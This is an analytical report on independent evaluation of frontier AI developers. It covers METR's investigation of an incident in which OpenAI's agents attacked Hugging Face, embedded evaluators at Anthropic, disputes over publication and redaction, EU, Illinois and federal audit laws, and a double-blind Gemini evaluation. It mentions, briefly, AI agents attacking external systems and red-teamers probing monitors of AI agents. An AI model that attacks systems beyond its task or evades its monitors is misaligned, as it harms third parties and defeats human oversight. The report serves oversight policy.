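OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could describe the terms of the investigation and state whether important information was missing. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

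While drafting, METR's researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. This pressure required no threat from OpenAI, because researchers who need another invitation have a reason to be tactful.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company released its own 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was outside the scope of its investigation. A commenter on the version of METR's report posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then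 taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted evaluators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and a law requiring it after severe incidents if companies would not agree. The criticism is fair as applied to the scope, but less fair as applied to OpenAI's conduct within it, since METR found the staff forthcoming and got most of the data it asked for.

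### From visits to embedded evaluators

METR had worked inside AI companies before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. METR's *Updates* list two further projects, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents and found new weaknesses.

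These visits were temporary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a permanent arrangement in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and immediately committed Anthropic to it. Each frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test models during training, the stage it had excluded in August.

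Amodei cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection is sound, because an AI company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can remove them, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Like the carmakers that signed the 2014 repair agreement, the AI companies have made a promise that the other side has little power to enforce.

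On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Anthropic also admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

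METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, was also working with the evaluator SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The team's six members have company computers and a place to work. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their access to internal tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. In practice this comes close to the parity rule that Apollo Research wants, but METR has this access by agreement, and other evaluators cannot claim it.

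### The dispute over publication

An evaluator inside a company may learn much that the public never hears. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Its account of the talks relies mainly on unnamed people who knew about them.

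The companies feared that embedded staff would learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and a ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare them and to find evaluators, since few people have the skills for this work.

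METR already has rules against leaks. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. The companies' worry about leaks is still reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

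Trade secrets pose a harder problem when they are also evidence of risk. If an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its users, the finding is of little use to other researchers without a description of the method, which is also what a competitor would most like to have. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

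According to the sources, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past this demand. Stan reports that both companies described their position to Reuters in milder terms. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to check and approve what newer partners write until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

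Anthropic's distinction has a practical justification, since new evaluators are more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But a right to approve a report includes the power to block it, and new evaluators may be the least able to resist. Anthropic has published no date or test for when a firm stops being new.

METR got better terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The full contracts do not seem to be public, so outsiders know the terms mainly from announcements, press reports and the notes METR attaches to its work.

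### The first major reports since October

On 5 November METR published two reports based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. The larger, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty.

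Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in forming this view. The company said the information could speed up other AI developers. Because Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down, this is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell which of the two explains a particular redaction.

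METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so other experts might have read it differently.

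The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what deep access can add. It compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the two versions differed. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally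 consistent with that number, but "about two" would have told readers more. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish a criticism of the company's wording.

A committee of the British Parliament then tried to see the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White did not offer the committee a confidential reading in the letter.

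Six weeks before METR's reports, the Brookings Institution's *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the promised access would produce useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test lets another team catch the first team's mistakes, but when the evidence is redacted, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do this.

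Anthropic says some information would help malicious people or competitors if published, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. METR's conclusions are better evidence than Anthropic's own assurances, as the comparison of the two risk reports shows. But they are much weaker evidence than a result others can check, and the weight they deserve depends on how independent METR is.

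### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which evaluators to let in. An evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports may not be invited, and the public may never learn that the company considered it. Anthropic has published criteria for its choices, but it also decides who meets them. Under these criteria, evaluators should, for example, understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

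METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from companies for its assessments, though it accepts free access and API credits. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could keep operating if any one company stopped cooperating. But its present work also depends on companies agreeing to give it access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy with donations.

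Evaluators' ties to AI companies can be social as well as financial. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators and developers' safety staff train in the same field, so a strict rule against such ties might exclude many of the people best able to do the work. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that these ties have not made METR deferential, but one disagreement is limited evidence.

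Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is large enough not to depend on fees from one AI developer. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it stands to benefit from their confidence in the technology. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how customers use AI in practice.

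Companies commonly pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not make an evaluation worthless. But financial auditors work under legal duties and professional standards, and embedded evaluators do not yet have an equivalent. A shared fund could pay evaluators without letting any one company set their fees. It would not make developers grant access, so some legislators have proposed bills to require it.

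## Laws on outside evaluation of AI models

Laws and bills on outside evaluation can create an audit duty, an inspection power or an access right. An audit duty requires a developer to hire an auditor, but the developer may still control most of what the auditor sees. An inspection power lets a government examine the model, but it does not help evaluators the government has not appointed. An access right lets evaluators demand what they need, as independent repairers can demand a carmaker's manuals.

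The European Union has had an inspection power backed by fines since August 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits starting in 2028. Neither gives evaluators in general a right to demand access to a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would give a strong version of that right to evaluators that a developer has hired.

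| | European Union | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit duty | Only a promise by developers that signed a voluntary code | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, every year, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| Inspection power | Yes | No | The government could order an assessment and read it in full |
| Access right | No | Only for the auditor the developer hires, with no separate penalty for refusal | For the evaluators the developer hires, with daily fines for refusal |

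### The European Commission's power to inspect

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law.

The European Commission holds the right to examine these models. Its AI Office normally first asks the developer for documents. If the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or activations, but its wording seems broad enough to cover tools for studying them.

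The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate AI models. An outside evaluator could therefore examine a model against the developer's wishes, but only on the Commission's behalf.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, and there is no well-known case so far of it forcing a developer to give access. The Commission may not use these powers, just as Europe's car approval authorities did not always use theirs.

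### What the EU code promises evaluators

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but not to let outsiders do so. Developers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to involving outsiders and can help them show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code promise to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The code lists some methods that might be enough, but does not make clear when each is necessary.

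The paper matches these three phrases to its own access levels. It takes "best practice" to mean testing a model mainly through its answers and chain of thought, and "more innovative" access to include the model's activations. A developer can choose the interpretation that suits it until the Commission objects.

Signatories may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating a full evaluation for every small update, but the developer itself compares the two models. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. That could easily happen because the field is so small, but it might also happen because the developer's terms put evaluators off.

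### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework and meets its reporting duties. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls but does not have to judge whether its models are safe. Because the developer sets its own risk thresholds, it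 could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

The Illinois law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not mention the company's staff, its computer systems or the model itself. An auditor could reasonably claim records of past safety tests, but would have a weaker claim to run new ones.

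The developer may forbid auditors from taking notes or making copies and require them to read documents on its premises. The law does not expressly require these restrictions to be reasonable.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though payment cannot depend on the result and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Miles Brundage, whose institute AVERI endorsed the bill, has suggested a stricter arrangement in which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. That would prevent developers from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

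Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency also receive a redacted version, so officials may know no more than the public about what was removed. The auditor must describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, which should help readers notice a superficial audit.

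Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law penalizes failing to have an audit, but does not separately penalize refusing an auditor access. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not count as an audit. Auditors cannot sue under the law, which leaves them in a weaker position than Massachusetts repair shops, which can sue carmakers.

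### What California and New York leave out

California and New York passed similar laws before Illinois did. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed basing a national standard on this shared approach, a process it calls "reverse federalism".

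The main difference is the audit requirement, which has no counterpart in the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

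SB 53 also requires developers to report some safety incidents, but it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not trigger this duty. Illinois's law likewise treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if someone dies or is injured, so a similar attack might go unreported there too. The law also does not require a special outside investigation after an incident.

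### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill's last listed action is its referral to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

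The bill includes an annual audit requirement much like the one in Illinois, but it would also give the auditor access to staff and systems. It would apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the US Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months.

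An IVO would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In a simple version, with benefits *B*, a possible loss *L* and a probability *p* of that loss, the model passes if

B > p × L, or p < B/L.

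If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model is acceptable only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. If one IVO puts the chance at 0.5% and another at 2%, they reach opposite conclusions, and today's tests cannot reliably tell such small probabilities apart. The bill would require each IVO to submit its methods to the Commerce Department for approval, but the department would face the same uncertainty.

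The access clause is the strongest in any of these laws or bills. The developer would have to give an IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information the IVO reasonably needs. Security conditions would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. It could also refer a refusal to the US attorney general, who could seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day.

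The maximum penalties differ greatly. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover refuses access for 100 days:

- In the EU, if the Commission had requested the access, it could fine the developer up to 3% × $20 billion = $600 million.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could reach 100 × $1 million = $100 million.
- In Illinois, a first violation would cost at most $1 million, and only if the attorney general could treat the refusal as a failure to have an audit.

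The FRONTIER Act would also give developers less control over findings. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The government could read the full report and its supporting evidence, while the public would get a redacted copy. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. Under these rules, Anthropic could not have withheld METR's evidence from the government, which it did with a British parliamentary committee.

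After a serious incident, the government could order an additional assessment. The bill defines any loss of control over a model as a serious incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. An IVO assessing OpenAI could then have asked for the training records that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation.

The developer would still choose its IVO. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether the free API credits that METR accepts are compatible with that independence. The department would also have to revoke the licence of an IVO that approved a model with inadequate precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The risk of losing a licence would give IVOs a reason to be strict, which matters because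 the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

A column in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for licensing private evaluators because adequate tests do not yet exist. It says that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", and that a licensed profession would attract money and talent. That is plausible, but the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first one able to do the work. If it licensed none, the requirement would never take effect, much as Maine's repair law stalled without its independent body.

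### Government testing as an alternative

A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release (outlined in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Department of Energy would run the programme, and a developer that did not take part could not release its model. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, violations would cost at least $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

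This would keep a product off the market until its maker cooperated, as the EPA's certificate does for cars, but it would not give private evaluators their own access.

In September 2026, a third bill seemed more likely to pass than either of these. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting it, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

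### Whether federal law would override state audits

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, disclosure of catastrophic risks or incident reporting. It would also stop states from enforcing such duties, so it would affect existing laws too. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

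The bill would, among other things, stop states from requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code. The bill's own access clause names none of these and refers only to "systems" and other necessary information. A developer could argue that because Congress named the weights in one provision and left them out of the other, it chose not to give IVOs access to them. If the argument succeeded, an IVO could not obtain the weights and a state could not require the developer to provide them.

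Unlike the federal car repair bill that Trahan criticised in May, the FRONTIER Act would replace a state rule, in this case the Illinois audit requirement, with a stronger one. But the federal audit would start a year after the bill became law, which could leave a period with no required audits. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, it would probably block the state audits due to begin in January 2028, and no federal audit would be due until December 2028.

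Illinois has a gentler solution, which lets a developer comply with the state law by following a federal one that the state has recognised as equivalent, provided the federal law also requires independent audits. A federal law could similarly override state audit requirements only once a comparable federal audit was in operation. However, Illinois bars its own cities from regulating frontier models at all.

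### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for AI legislation. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and federal law should override state law only "surgically", on the specific safety functions it covers. Quartz (2026) reported that the government would also gain the power to block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks.

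In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed catastrophes would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour limit, but counts it from when the IVO identifies the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found a danger in the first week of a three-month assessment might not have to report it until the end.

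Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A judge in Washington would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days before any court reviewed the order.

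Anthropic said the draft represented its June proposals, but the two differ in at least one important way. According to Quartz, the June framework covered four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. According to Politico, the draft's power to block a model covers only the first three. METR examined the fourth, AI that speeds up its own development, at Anthropic in the autumn.

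Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The criticism of the evaluators' position is sound, because registration gives the government less control over who evaluates than a licence does. The concern about weakening today's law also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, which would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, although its orders would be much easier to issue than the draft's. Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

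In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. It would also require companies to accept embedded evaluators, whom they could not then dismiss at will. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. This objection has some force if developers choose and pay their own evaluators, but much less if the government can stop their training runs.

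### Testers who have no agreement

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer. But safety testing often involves asking the model for things the developer prohibits, so the developer may close the tester's account or sue. In 2024 more than 300 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour against both.

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act gives outside evaluators general legal protection. Illinois protects whistleblowers only if they are employees who work on the risk of safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act's protection from lawsuits covers licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under either, a member of the public could report a serious incident to the authorities, but the authorities would not have to review the report. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith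 security researchers with hacking. The policy does not bind companies, and a test for deception or bias may not count as security research.

The EU code goes further. Its signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against any of these evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. These publication terms are better than those OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly offering embedded evaluators in early October. But evaluators have to apply to the developer, which sets the selection criteria, so the promise not to retaliate does not clearly protect those the developer has turned down.

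American researchers also sought an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks, so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI models. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting such research, but the Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The office found that the researchers' main problems, such as closed accounts and restrictive terms of service, came from the developers' control of their own platforms and not from the ban.

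That reasoning is persuasive. A car owner already possesses the car's software and may need only legal permission to bypass its digital lock, whereas a frontier developer's customer usually has only an account, which the developer can close regardless of what copyright law allows. The next exemptions are due in October 2027, but even a successful request would not oblige a developer to keep a tester's account open.

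## Giving access without leaking the model

The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose reasonable security conditions on evaluators, and voluntary agreements already contain such conditions. Whether a condition is reasonable depends on what an evaluator could leak, and on whether another safeguard would prevent the leak with less harm to the evaluation.

### What a developer could lose

The weights are the most important part to protect, because anyone who stole them could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and weak protection.

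Knowledge of training methods could help a rival build a similar model without stealing weights. US prosecutors have accused a former Google employee of taking information about the company's AI data centres for a similar purpose. That case involved an insider, and few known leaks involved evaluators.

Giving outsiders access can also expose users' data. In 2025 hackers stole digital keys belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large amounts of customer data.

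A developer also has to protect details that would help an attacker, such as the design of its safety filters. An evaluator's findings need the same protection, since a list of questions that get past a model's safeguards is also a guide to misusing it.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues rate eight kinds of access in an Access–Risk Matrix. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table shows their ratings for five dangers, with a dash where they gave none.

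| Kind of access | Stolen model | Copied methods | Tampering | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
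| Results of earlier tests | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools connected to the model | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| System prompt and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |

The full matrix also covers harmful use of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after it should have ended. It has no separate rating for users' data. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the most dangerous kind of access. They rank questions and earlier test results lowest overall, although they give the system prompt and settings no "high" in any column, which makes those look safer.

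Even ordinary questions carry some risk, because a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

The row for reading internals covers both copying the weights and seeing the activations, which are very different permissions. An evaluator who needs activations can get them through a tool that never releases the weights. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested used only 256 numbers from each layer. A developer could therefore cite the row's "high" rating for theft to refuse a test that carries much less risk.

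The ratings came from three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts in all, including AI developers' staff, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google funded the project, but evaluators helped shape the ratings, so they don't just reflect developers' arguments for secrecy. The ratings are still judgements about what could happen, because companies disclose few incidents, some of the threats are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how often evaluators leak anything.

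### Safeguards that expose the test

Hurel and colleagues match each danger with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. A developer can guard against theft, for example, by using a computing environment that blocks exports, screening the evaluator's staff and requiring them to destroy their data afterwards. It can also require physical security keys in case passwords are stolen, and make access expire automatically in case accounts are forgotten. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures and shares responsibility for most of the others.

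Many of these measures do not reduce an evaluator's independence. For example, an account that closes on the agreed date does not affect what the evaluator finds before then. But the list also includes logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their questions, which would let the developer see what is in the test.

Evaluators have good reason to hide their questions. If the questions end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident, the next model can do well on the test without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Developers have usually promised not to record the questions, but an evaluator who sends them through an API has to trust that promise.

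### The double-blind test of Gemini

In the summer of 2026 Google let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in a way meant to protect both sides' secrets. The main evaluator, Brundage's institute AVERI, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains a safety test called AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions about content harmful in Singapore.

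*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google kept the model's weights and some of its software secret from the evaluators, who kept their questions and the model's answers secret from Google. Google explains that previously, either the evaluators had to risk handing over their questions or the developer had to risk handing over the weights.

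Both sides instead sent their material to a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. The processor encrypts everything in its memory with a key it creates at the start and destroys at the end. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the computer's operating system cannot read that memory. The processor also calculates a hash of the loaded software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip, so anyone who knows the correct hash can check which software is running before sending any data.

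OpenMined, a non-profit group, supplied the software that coordinated the test, called PySyft. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares its questions and the code for the test.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
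3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange imitation versions of the model and the questions to develop it.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved, and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

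The blacked-out code is the hardest part to make safe, because it could contain an instruction to send AVERI's questions to Google. The procedure therefore restricts this code to functions on an approved list. These functions do arithmetic, such as adding two tables of numbers, and cannot send anything out of the enclave. A program checks that the code uses no other functions, so an evaluator can approve it without knowing what it calculates.

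Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its questions. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a small set of figures. Neither published a safety score, so the public learned that such a test was possible but not how the model performed.

### What AVERI still had to take on trust

The test did not fully follow its design. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering work. AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it had to trust Google about the kind of code the list was meant to control.

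Google owned both the computers and the model in this test, which weakened the protection further. An enclave normally protects a customer from the company that owns the computers, which could cheat only with the chipmaker's help. Here, Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild an identical copy to check the hash, because the build process uses private keys. The arrangement therefore protected better against an accidental leak than against a determined attempt by Google to see the questions.

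A correct hash also doesn't show that customers use the same model. Google supplied the weights, and the published procedure has no step that compares them with those in its public product. A dishonest developer could submit a specially prepared model, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in the laboratory. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a way for users to verify that the model they are using passed the audit. Another possibility is to recognise a model from its answers, but Brundage and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet understand the limits of this method well.

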